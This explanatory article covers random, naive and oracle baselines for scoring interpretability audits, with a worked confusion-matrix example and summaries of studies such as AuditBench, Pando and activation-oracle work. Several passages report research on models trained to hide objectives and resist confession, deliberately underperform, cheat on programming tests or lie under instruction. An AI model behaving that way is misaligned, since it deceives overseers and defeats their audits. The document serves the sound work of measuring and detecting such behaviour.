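# Random, Naive and Oracle Baselines in Interpretability Audits, and What an Accuracy Score Means Beside Them

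## What does an interpretability audit score, and what is a baseline for?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, while ordinary testing looks only at its answers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. An interpretability audit uses these activations, or the trained weights that produce them, to find a property or behaviour of the model, such as a hidden objective or an ability that further training has damaged. Researchers usually sum up the result in a score. Whether a score such as 92% accuracy means the method works depends on what a guess would have scored on the same test. A baseline is the score of such a guess, or of some other reference procedure, on the same items.

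Some audits look for abilities that a developer damaged unintentionally by fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of text, either to adapt it to a job or to make it forget something. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets worse at chemistry after its developer removes biology from it. The auditor has the model from before and after fine-tuning and must identify the subject categories in which it got worse. The paper presents a method, MNEME, that looks for these side effects, and is the main published case in which one team compared its own results with random, naive and oracle baselines.

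Where a subject has a good exam, giving it to both models is probably better than auditing their internals. But an exam covers only what its designers thought to ask, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, and researchers hope that audits of the internals will catch damage that no exam covers. They therefore test an audit method first on subjects that do have exams, so they can check its answers.

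### From activations to a list of flags

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. Raw activations are hard to compare because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many methods therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or sparse feature, matches one concept that a person can name, such as chemical reactions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if it both predicts the concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. If the features for chemistry have weakened in the fine-tuned model, the method marks chemistry as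 damaged.

That chain can fail at several points. For example, fine-tuning sometimes rotates the direction that represents a concept, and Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating a supposedly new feature as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Any verdict based on such features calls for the same caution.

Researchers score the audit as a series of yes-or-no judgements, one for each item. Here the items are subject categories; in other audits they are single features or whole models. The detection method flags the items it classifies as affected. Researchers compare its flags with the ground truth, the labels they accept as correct. Items labelled as affected in the ground truth are positives, and all others are negatives.

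Those labels depend on how much accuracy a category must lose to count as worse. Kassem and colleagues list the ten categories in which the model Llama-3-8B lost most after unlearning, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. Professional medicine fell from 0.746 to 0.257, which is clearly worse. College chemistry fell from 0.45 to 0.39, a difference of six answers on a hundred-question exam, which may be noise. With a cut-off of ten percentage points, seven categories are positive for this model. With a cut-off of five, all ten are, and perhaps some that are not on the list. For Zephyr-7B, another model in the study, the same two cut-offs give two positives and four. Changing the cut-off could therefore change a method's score even if the method flagged the same categories.

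Researchers can avoid the cut-off by planting the answer themselves. A model organism is a model trained to have a known hidden property, so that others can score their audits of it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms built around 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained not to confess. In its tests, the auditor is a language model that investigates and writes down ten guesses. A second model then decides whether any guess captures the planted behaviour, which reduces an open-ended investigation to one yes or no per run.

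A model organism's label is about as certain as a label can be, but the model itself may be unusual. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a behaviour into a model can also damage its general abilities. Across 19 organisms, a simple tool that reads words off the activations did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A detection rate measured on damaged organisms may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on undamaged models.

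### The example audit

In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model and tests it before and after in 50 subject categories. The model gets worse by more than the cut-off in nine of them. An auditor who has not seen the test results runs a detection method on the internals of the two versions. The method flags seven categories, six of which are among the nine that got worse.

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts such judgements by flag and label. Linköping University's *Foundations of Machine Learning* recommends drawing one for every classifier, because it gives more information than any single number.

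| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 true positives | 1 false positive | 7 |
| Not flagged | 3 false negatives | 40 true negatives | 43 |
| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items that the method judges correctly | (6 + 40) / 50 | 92% |
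| Precision | share of flagged items that are positive | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| Recall | share of positive items that the method flags | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 6) / (2 × 6 + 1 + 3) | 0.75 |
| Prevalence | share of items that are positive | 9 / 50 | 18% |
| Flag rate | share of items that the method flags | 7 / 50 | 14% |

Prevalence, unlike the others, is a property of the test set, so it would be 18% whichever method the auditor tried. The flag rate depends on the method but doesn't measure whether the flags are right.

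Precision and recall matter to the developer for different reasons. A flag from this method is right six times in seven, and the one false alarm leads only to a retest of a healthy category. The three misses are more serious because the developer will release the model believing those abilities are intact. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* also calls recall "probability of detection", which is arguably a better name for an audit, since the two-thirds recall here means that a third of the damage went undetected.

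F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean. This mean stays near the lower of the two, so a high value for one does not make up for a low value for the other. An auditor who flagged all 50 categories would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 18%. The ordinary average of those is 59%, which looks passable, but the F1 is 0.31.

### What an empty list scores

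An auditor who never opens the model could report that no category got worse. That report would be wrong about nine categories and right about the other 41, so its accuracy would be 41/50, or 82%, ten points below the detection method's. Its recall would be zero because it found none of the damage, and its precision would be undefined because it flagged nothing.

Those ten points are a difference of five categories out of 50, which follows from the confusion matrix. Compared with the empty list, the method gains one correct judgement for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so its lead is (6 − 1)/50. The empty list also gets the 40 true negatives right, and these make up most of the method's 46 correct judgements.

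The same arithmetic can make a good method look worthless. Suppose a second method flagged all nine damaged categories and nine healthy ones. A developer could retest those 18 instead of all 50 and miss nothing, which would be excellent for a first screening. The method's accuracy is (9 + 32)/50, again 82%. Accuracy cannot distinguish a thorough search from no search on this list because only nine of the 50 categories are damaged.

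The same problem occurs in audits of real models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, but they would have classified three correctly if they had called every model benign without examining any of them.

### What the three baselines are for

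Comparing a method with the empty list shows whether the method beats doing nothing, but not where its correct flags came from. Published work often doesn't show this either. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's standing problems, because without them it is unclear whether a method has extracted anything meaningful from a model. Random, naive and oracle baselines each help answer a different part of that question.

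Luck is the simplest explanation of any hit, so an auditor can use a random baseline, which flags each item independently with a fixed probability, to check whether a method's score could be luck. The standard warning about chance results comes from brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis typical of the time found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, and that among many comparisons some will succeed by chance. An audit with a long list of items can produce hits by chance in the same way.

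A score can also be far above chance even if the model's internals contributed nothing to it. If a developer has removed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model, most people would guess that the model got worse at virology and medicine. The naive baseline is this kind of guess. A person or a language model reads what the fine-tuning was about and picks the categories that sound related, without looking inside the model. An auditor compares the detection method with this baseline to find out whether reading the activations helped. If the guess does as well as the method, the method's score is no evidence that it did.

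Some evidence supports this worry, although it comes from comparisons with methods that can see the model's answers, which are harder to beat than a naive guess. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved method in which a language model describes behavioural differences in plain words performs about as well as one built on sparse autoencoders. In the AuditBench tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an auditor that could only chat with the target identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When the auditor also had a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty, the rate fell to 22.3%. Reported alone, 22.3% might have looked like a modest success, because these models hide their behaviour well. Other tools that work on the internals did better. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession,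 the average success rate was 46.9% with such tools and 40.2% without them.

The oracle, at the other end of the scale, is a reference procedure that answers from the ground truth, so in the example audit it flags the nine damaged categories and nothing else. It is useless as a detector, since an auditor who had the true answers would not need an audit, but it shows how much a method could improve on the empty list. The oracle judges all 50 categories correctly and the empty list judges 41 correctly. The detection method gets five more right than the empty list, out of a possible nine.

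## What does a random Bernoulli baseline score?

A Bernoulli trial is a random event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability, such as the toss of a coin. To build a random Bernoulli baseline, an auditor tosses a coin for each item on the list and flags the item when the coin lands heads. The auditor chooses only the probability of heads, q, which determines how many items are flagged on average. The auditor then scores these flags against the ground truth, as for a detection method. Any single run can be lucky or unlucky, so the auditor repeats the procedure many times and averages the scores.

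A random baseline's average score can often be calculated with a formula instead of estimated by simulation. *CGBench* (2025), a test of language models on clinical genetics, uses both methods. For a task about choosing evidence codes, its random baseline is the average over 100 random picks of five codes for each example. For a task with two possible answers, "met" or "not met", the expected score follows from the probability of guessing "met".

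### Deriving the scores

Let p be the prevalence. The coin flip is independent of the item, so the probability that an item is both positive and flagged is p times q. The other cells of the confusion matrix follow in the same way. The last column gives the expected counts for a fair coin in the example audit, where p is 9/50, or 0.18.

| Cell | Probability for one item | Expected count with a fair coin |
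|---|---|---|
| True positive | pq | 4.5 |
| False positive | (1 − p)q | 20.5 |
| False negative | p(1 − q) | 4.5 |
| True negative | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 20.5 |

Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells, qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Precision is pq divided by q, the share of all items flagged, so it equals p, the share of items that are positive. Recall equals q because the coin flags positives at the same rate as everything else. Combining precision and recall gives an F1 of about 2pq/(p + q). An appendix to *Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same formulas to judge a classifier of materials.

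The F1 formula is approximate because F1's denominator includes the number of flags, which varies from run to run. With 50 items and a fair coin, the error is only about 0.001. The fair coin in the example audit has an expected accuracy of 50%, precision of 18%, recall of 50% and F1 of about 0.26. The detection method scores higher on all four, with 92%, 86%, 67% and 0.75.

### Why a fair coin cannot reveal imbalance

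When q is one half, the accuracy formula becomes p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for any p. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove more generally that a uniform guess among m labels is right with probability 1/m, however unevenly the labels are distributed.

A fair coin would thus score 50% on average whether nine, 25 or 49 of the categories had got worse. The detection method beats the coin by 42 points, but that comparison doesn't show that an empty list scores 82%. A significance test against the coin is even more misleading. A fair coin gets 41 or more of 50 categories right in only about three runs in a million, so an auditor who handed in a blank report, which gets 41 right, would appear to have overwhelming evidence of detection.

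Rescaling the score does not remove the problem if zero on the new scale is the accuracy of a coin flip. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares tests with different numbers of answer options on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, and it sets chance at one half for yes-or-no judgements. That makes sense for comparing tests of different formats, but on the same scale the empty list in the example audit would score 0.64 and the detection method 0.84.

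An easy remedy is to report a second baseline. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports the accuracy of random choice, which is 50% for features with two values, alongside the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent value. Readers can see how much the two baselines differ.

### Guessing at a better rate

Rearranging the accuracy formula gives (1 − p) − q(1 − 2p), which for the example audit is 0.82 − 0.64q. Accuracy falls linearly as q rises, because a random flag is right 18% of the time and a category left unflagged is right 82% of the time. The constant rules are the ends of this line, with flag-none at q = 0 and flag-all at q = 1.

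| Guess | Average number of flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-none rule (q = 0) | 0 | 82% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Random draw of exactly seven | 7 | 73% | 18% | 14% | 0.16 |
| Coin matched to prevalence (q = 0.18) | 9 | 70% | 18% | 18% | 0.18 |
| Fair coin (q = 0.5) | 25 | 50% | 18% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Flag-all rule (q = 1) | 50 | 18% | 18% | 100% | 0.31 |

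*MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values, matches the coin to the prevalence so that it flags about as many items as there are positives. The paper shows that the coin's precision, recall and F1 then all equal the prevalence. In one of its tasks, 19.23% of the labels are positive, so the random F1 is 0.1923. That is a low baseline, since by the formula above a fair coin would get an F1 of about 0.28 on the same task, and flagging everything would get 0.32. A classifier with an F1 of 0.25 would beat the matched coin but lose to the other two baselines.

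To use the matched coin, the auditor must also know the prevalence, which is part of the ground truth. Drawing as many items at random as the method flagged requires only the method's output. In the example audit, that means drawing seven of the 50 categories without replacement. The number of damaged categories among the seven follows the hypergeometric distribution, with an average of 7 × 9/50, or 1.26.

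I find no better random comparison for a single list of flags, if the question is whether the method chose the right categories.

Both lists contain seven flags, so any difference between them comes from which categories they flag. Seven random flags hit six or more of the damaged categories about once in 29,000 draws (Fisher's exact test). A random list needs at least four hits to beat the empty list, which happens in about 1.5% of draws.

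How well a real system seems to perform can depend on which of these guesses it is compared with. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that accept sound can recognise a speaker's emotion from the voice. On recordings of sarcastic and ironic speech, the model Baichuan-Omni-1.5 chose the right emotion 36.0% of the time. A uniform guess among the options would score 10.0%, far below the model. A random guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does would score 31.0%, only 5 points below it, and always naming the most common emotion would score 39.0%, 3 points above it.

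When every item has the same label, we can't judge a method's ability by comparing it with a guess matched to its own answers. In another of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the correct answer was always "neutral", and Gemini 2.5 Pro and its matched guess both scored 96.6%. The scores are equal because accuracy on such a set is just the rate at which the model answers "neutral", and the matched guess uses the same rate.

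### The best guess that ignores the input

There are many ways to guess at random, so a researcher could pick one that their method happens to beat. To prevent this, *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) looks for the strongest guess possible without examining the items. It compares a good baseline to the bar in a high jump, which separates professionals from amateurs only at the right height.

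The method starts by flagging a fixed number of items at random. With that number fixed, the count of true positives determines the other three cells of the confusion matrix. Most measures, including F1, are then linear functions of that count. Because the count's average is known, their expected scores can be calculated exactly. The last step is to compare the expected scores for every possible number of flags and keep the best.

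The random baseline with the highest expected accuracy flags nothing when positives are the minority and everything when they are the majority. For F1, the best baseline always flags everything. In the example audit, the baseline scores are therefore 82% for accuracy, from flagging nothing, and 0.31 for F1, from flagging everything. Expected precision is 18% for any number of flags above zero. Flagging everything gives a recall of 100%, which no method can beat, and van de Bijl and colleagues conclude that a measure of this kind is not a reliable guide to overall performance.

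Trained classifiers sometimes score below these baselines. In a dataset where 139 of 303 patients had heart disease, flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.63. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on 90% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Two of them, a decision tree and a method that copies the labels of the most similar patients, scored below the F1 baseline. The test set had only about 30 patients, so some of that shortfall may be due to chance.

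Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, prove that no other guess that ignores the input does better. Some fixed list of flags matches the ground truth perfectly, and anyone who wrote it down by accident would score 100%. To remove the effect of such luck, they average each guess's score over every possible order of the test items. Only the number of flags then matters, so any blind guess amounts to a mixture of random draws of different sizes, and a mixture cannot score higher on average than the best draw in it.

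Pries and colleagues mention two advantages of the baseline. It labels all items together, so it can flag an exact number of them, and for accuracy it requires knowing whether positives are the majority. Neither seems serious for an audit, where most developers could guess that fewer than half of the categories got worse. A more important restriction is that the theorem covers only guesses that ignore the input and treat all items as interchangeable. Someone who reads the names of the categories is using the input, and can score well above these baselines without examining the model's internals.

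### How far luck can carry one guess

All the scores so far are averages, and a single run can score well above or below them. For a coin with probability q and a list of n items, the standard deviation of accuracy is the square root of q(1 − q)/n. *CGBench* reports a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points for a fair coin on 242 items. For a fair coin on the 50 categories of the example audit, it is 7.1 points, and about 97% of runs score between 36% and 64%.

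Recall varies more because it depends only on the positives. A fair coin finds at least six of the nine damaged categories in about a quarter of runs, which equals or beats the detection method's recall of 67%. The coin flags about 25 categories in doing so, and readers could tell from its low precision that it was guessing, but not if the audit published only recall.

High accuracy is easier to reach by luck on a short list. With 14 items, a fair coin gets ten or more right about 9% of the time. An accuracy of 71% (ten of 14) is therefore weak evidence that a method does better than guessing, although it is 21 points above the coin's average score.

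### The best of many guesses

Auditors rarely run a method only once. They may be able to vary the layer it reads, the dictionary size and the cut-off for raising a flag, and it is natural to try several settings and report the best result. Suppose 20 people each answer the same 14 items by tossing a fair coin. Each person has a 91% chance of getting fewer than ten right. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.91^20, or about 15%, so there is about an 85% chance that at least one of them gets ten or more right.

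Yauney and Mimno use this reasoning to argue that a researcher who reports the best of t attempts should compare it with the best of t random guessers, rather than with one. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right, the probability that all t do so is F(k) to the power t, and the expected best score follows from that. For 100 items with two possible labels and ten attempts, the expected best is 57.5%. For the 14 items and 20 coins above, it is about 74%. With 1,000 items, it takes more than 10,000 attempts for the expected best to reach 57.5%, so the correction matters mainly on small test sets.

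Yauney and Mimno studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. They took six models and 16 tasks, tried up to 200 sets of examples for each, and kept the best score. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary random baseline, but only 199 beat the best score expected from the same number of random guessers, so 22% of the apparent successes failed the stricter test. The conditions were deliberately hard, with small, heavily compressed models. When Yauney and Mimno applied the same test to another team's results, which had higher scores and only ten attempts each, 3.3% of the successes on one group of tasks failed it.

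This baseline still guesses uniformly, so it needs adjusting for an audit with few positives. If each of 20 attempts flips a fair coin for each of the 50 categories, the best attempt has an expected accuracy of about 63%, far below the empty list's 82%. The auditor can instead take the best of 20 random draws of seven categories. At least one of these draws beats the empty list about 25% of the time, so a narrow lead over 82% would mean little after 20 attempts. Six hits would still be impressive, because the best of 20 draws gets six or more only about once in 1,400 tries. These figures assume independent attempts. Settings of one method often flag much the same categories, in which case 20 settings amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts and the baseline is somewhat too high.

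Testing once on a fresh set of items avoids the problem, because the resulting score is not the best of several attempts. Yauney and Mimno tested how well each baseline predicts success on such a set. Predictions based on the ordinary baseline were right in 82% of cases and those based on the stronger one in 79%, but the ordinary baseline produced many more false predictions of success. Where fresh items are scarce, as they are when each one is a whole subject category, readers need to know how many attempts came before the published score. For example, the "up to 95% accuracy" that Kassem and colleagues report for MNEME across five models and three scenarios is the highest of several results. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 conference papers on in-context learning for this information. Three disclosed that they reported the best of several prompts, and one of those three gave the number of times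 it had used the test items.

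## What does a naive baseline chosen by meaning show?

A random draw treats virology and accounting alike, whereas the naive baseline measures how far common sense about the fine-tuning topic goes.

An auditor builds a naive baseline by giving a person or language model the fine-tuning topic and the list of items, then asking which items the fine-tuning probably affected. The guesser never sees the audited model's weights, activations or answers.

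In the example audit, the guesser flags ten of the 50 categories, and five of those ten got worse.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-none rule | 0 | 0 | 82% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Naive guess | 5 | 5 | 82% | 50% | 56% | 0.53 |
| Detection method | 6 | 1 | 92% | 86% | 67% | 0.75 |

The guess ties with the empty list on accuracy because it makes as many correct flags as false ones. It is much better than chance, since ten random flags would hit 1.8 damaged categories on average, and would hit five or more in only about 1 in 100 draws. A developer who retested just the ten guessed categories would find more than half the damage. F1 reflects this better than accuracy does, at 0.53 for the guess and 0.31 for flagging everything.

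### Choices that make the guess strong or weak

The guesser's knowledge matters most when the damage is indirect. It is easy to connect virology with medicine, but harder to predict that a model without biology will also get worse at chemistry. Kassem and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to make the guesses, and in one case its guesses beat their method. A smaller model would probably have been easier to beat.

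The auditor also decides how much to tell the guesser. The auditor might give the topic as a single word or as a full description of the training text, and could add that the developer removed knowledge instead of adding it, or say how many categories got worse. Even a list of possible answers helps a lot. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Despite the name, they have no access to the ground truth and are often wrong. Four of them had to name a word that another model was hiding. Restricting the answer to 20 candidate words raised the accuracy of all four, and more than doubled it in the best case. If the naive guesser picks from a list, the detection method should have the same list.

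The number of flags also matters. Suppose the guesser ranks all 50 categories from most to least likely to have got worse, and the auditor tries different cutoffs.

| Flags allowed | Damaged categories hit | Accuracy | F1 | Detection method's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 88% | 0.57 | 4 points |
| 7 | 4 | 84% | 0.50 | 8 points |
| 10 | 5 | 82% | 0.53 | 10 points |
| 20 | 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 22 points |

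The guesser has the same information in every row, but the method's lead over it ranges from 4 to 22 points depending on how many flags the guesser is allowed. An auditor who always allows it as many flags as the method raised, seven in this case, can't choose the row that makes the method look best.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect if the guesser is a language model. "Which of these subjects are related to biology?" tends to produce a longer list than "Which of these subjects would a model get worse at after losing its knowledge of biology?" Suppose the auditor tries five prompts, each producing ten flags, and they correctly flag three, four, five, five and six damaged categories. The average accuracy is about 80%, and the best is 86%. The detection method beats the average by 12 points and the best by 6. An auditor who tried several settings of the method and kept the best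 one should also try several prompts and keep the best one.

Finally, the guesser must answer before anyone knows which categories got worse. A person who has seen the exam results can't forget them, and a language model may have been trained on published results about the same fine-tuning.

### What a lead over the guess supports

The detection method in the example audit beats the naive guess by ten points in accuracy and 0.22 in F1. If the guesser was competent, this gap is evidence that the method used information beyond the topic's description.

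A poor guesser would make the same method look much better. Suppose the guesser's ten flags hit only two damaged categories, about as many as a random draw would. Its accuracy would be 70%, and the method would lead by 22 points. More than half of that lead would come from the poor guess, since a better guesser could have scored 12 points higher from the topic alone.

Even when a detection method outscores a competent guesser, the advantage may not come from the activations. Many detection methods use a language model to name each feature from the texts that trigger it. If that model has more general knowledge than the guesser, that knowledge could explain the higher score. Using the same language model for naming and guessing rules out this explanation.

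A method that only ties with the naive guess may still be useful, because the guess relies on knowing the topic and the method may not. Kassem and colleagues designed MNEME to work without the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor whom the developer has told nothing could not make the naive guess, and would benefit from a method that did as well.

### Auditors who may question the model

Real auditors can usually do more than read a topic and a list. An auditor with black-box access can ask the model questions, and one with white-box access can also examine its weights and activations. A black-box auditor is a stronger baseline than the naive guesser, so beating one is better evidence that examining the weights and activations was useful.

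In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues compared auditing with and without white-box tools, using the same evidence. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy follows its own hidden decision tree, using one to four of the fields. An auditing agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers and writes down its guess at the rule. A second language model then applies that rule to the other 90 test inputs. Some agents also receive the output of one white-box tool, computed on the same ten inputs.

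A third of the models learned to explain their true rule after each answer, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned a false explanation based on other fields. The table shows the share of the remaining decisions that each approach predicted correctly.

| Evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten input-output pairs only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
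| Pairs and the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Pairs and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Pairs and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Pairs and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Pairs only, vote among decision trees that fit them | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to the answer, was the best white-box tool. It added 4.7 points where the models gave no explanation and 3.7 where they gave a false one, with margins of error of about two points on each score. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Where the models explained their answers truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool.

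Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool measures. The scores from relevance patching depend mainly on whether a field affects the decision. The output of the other tools depends mostly on which field it is and what value it has, so it is much the same whichever rule the model has learned.

The last row of the table comes from a simple program with no language model, which collects decision trees that fit the ten pairs and takes a majority vote. On models with false explanations, it finished only 0.2 points behind relevance patching, a white-box tool. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor couldn't count on. Still, the agents evidently didn't get everything they could out of the ten pairs, so part of a tool's lead may come from making up for an agent's poor reasoning.

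A theorem in the same paper helps to separate the two effects. Let D be the input-output pairs, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. For the best possible predictor, adding W raises accuracy by at most √(I(Y; W | D, V, X)/2). Here I is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If W adds no information about Y, the best predictor gains nothing from it. This guarantee holds only for the best predictor, so an ordinary agent could still gain from a tool that merely points out a pattern it had overlooked in the pairs.

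#### How much effort the black-box auditor makes

In the AuditBench tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent that could only chat with the target succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box agents with a helper succeeded in 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%, more than any agent with a white-box tool. The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on them and returned the results. In one version, the target continued raw text instead of replying in a chat, and in another it wrote the user's next message. Agents using the same techniques without the helper succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than plain chat.

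On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools averaged 46.9%, which beat plain chat, but text completion with the helper reached 86.6%. On models trained more strongly against confession, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by nearly four points on average. An auditor with a white-box tool can therefore do better than one who only chats with the model, but much worse than one who questions it systematically.

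The comparison is not entirely fair to the white-box tools. Three of the five read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the helper wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of prompts. The agents also failed to use some good evidence. When a target had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions.

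#### Lie detection from the reply alone

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) increased an auditor's access one step at a time. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to distinguish lies from honest replies by four large language models. In the main test, the models answered true-or-false questions, and a hidden instruction told them either to be truthful or to deceive. The most restricted probe had access only to the question and the reply. Others also had access to the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and then to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

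Goyal and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 however common lies are. Probes given only the text scored from 0.78 on the model Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. Without the text-only scores for comparison, an AUROC of 0.91 would have looked good for a white-box method.

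On average, access to the first hidden layer raised the probes' score by 0.13, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More training data made up for much of the lack of access. Probes given no hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, and probes given one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on only 100.

However, the text-only probe was a weak baseline because it received only a compressed count of word pieces, without their order. A lie in this test is a wrong answer to a factual question that the model can answer correctly, so a language model that knew the facts could probably catch many of the lies just by checking the answers. The hidden layers might have a much smaller lead over that kind of baseline.

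The model was given the instruction to lie but the probes were not, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that traces of it in the hidden layers' activations may also explain part of the result. When they tested the probes with full access on other kinds of lies, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probe for Llama scored 0.49 on one kind, in which a model avoids the answer it would normally give because the user has stated a harmful purpose.

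### Reading the model or rebuilding its input

A model's activations contain much of the text it has just read, so a tool can recover that text and answer questions about it as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. It requires access to the model's internals, but an auditor who already has the text learns nothing new about the model from it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that use a language model to describe activations in words. LIT trains the model for this task, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without that training. The researchers asked factual questions, such as what currency is used in a country named in the input. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text instead of activations. With Llama 3, the text-only baseline and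 LIT both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method scored higher than LIT on four of the six kinds of question, sometimes only slightly, and eight points lower on the other two, both about athletes. LIT could therefore have got most of its correct answers by reconstructing the input text, although this doesn't prove that it did.

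Their next experiment separated what the audited model had learned from what the describing model had learned. They trained the audited model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which no other model could have learned. Both methods then scored zero on every kind of fact, although the audited model had learned them. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the describing model on the facts. A faithful description of the audited model's activations should have contained none of them, yet the two methods produced the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so luck explains some of this, but probably not the higher figures. The answers apparently came from the describing models' own training.

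#### The secret-word test

One way to rule out text inversion is to ask about something that is not in the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles* with models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, each model hints at a secret word without writing it. Other models tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender, or follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The activation oracle received a model's activations from a prompt, along with a direct question about the secret.

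On Taboo, the activation oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Both comparisons are with other methods that open the model, so they don't show whether opening it was necessary. The activation oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. That black-box method was very simple. It started the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence.

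A person who knew the 20 Taboo words and picked one at random would be right 5% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier white-box method. The activation oracle did not have the list, so its 21% is more impressive than the comparison with 5% suggests. Text inversion is also unlikely to explain this result, because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the model's training data. The encoded instructions are a weaker test because the prompt contains them in base64, a standard encoding that many language models can read.

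Other uses of these tools are more open to the objection. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. Most of their training is in predicting the words near an activation, which is practice at text inversion. An activation oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own knowledge, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

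Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train the habit away. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. In tests they had designed to resist text inversion, training an activation oracle on these questions raised its score from 0.24 to 0.31, on a scale where chance is zero. They concede that in many settings an auditor could get the same insight by reading the model's reasoning directly.

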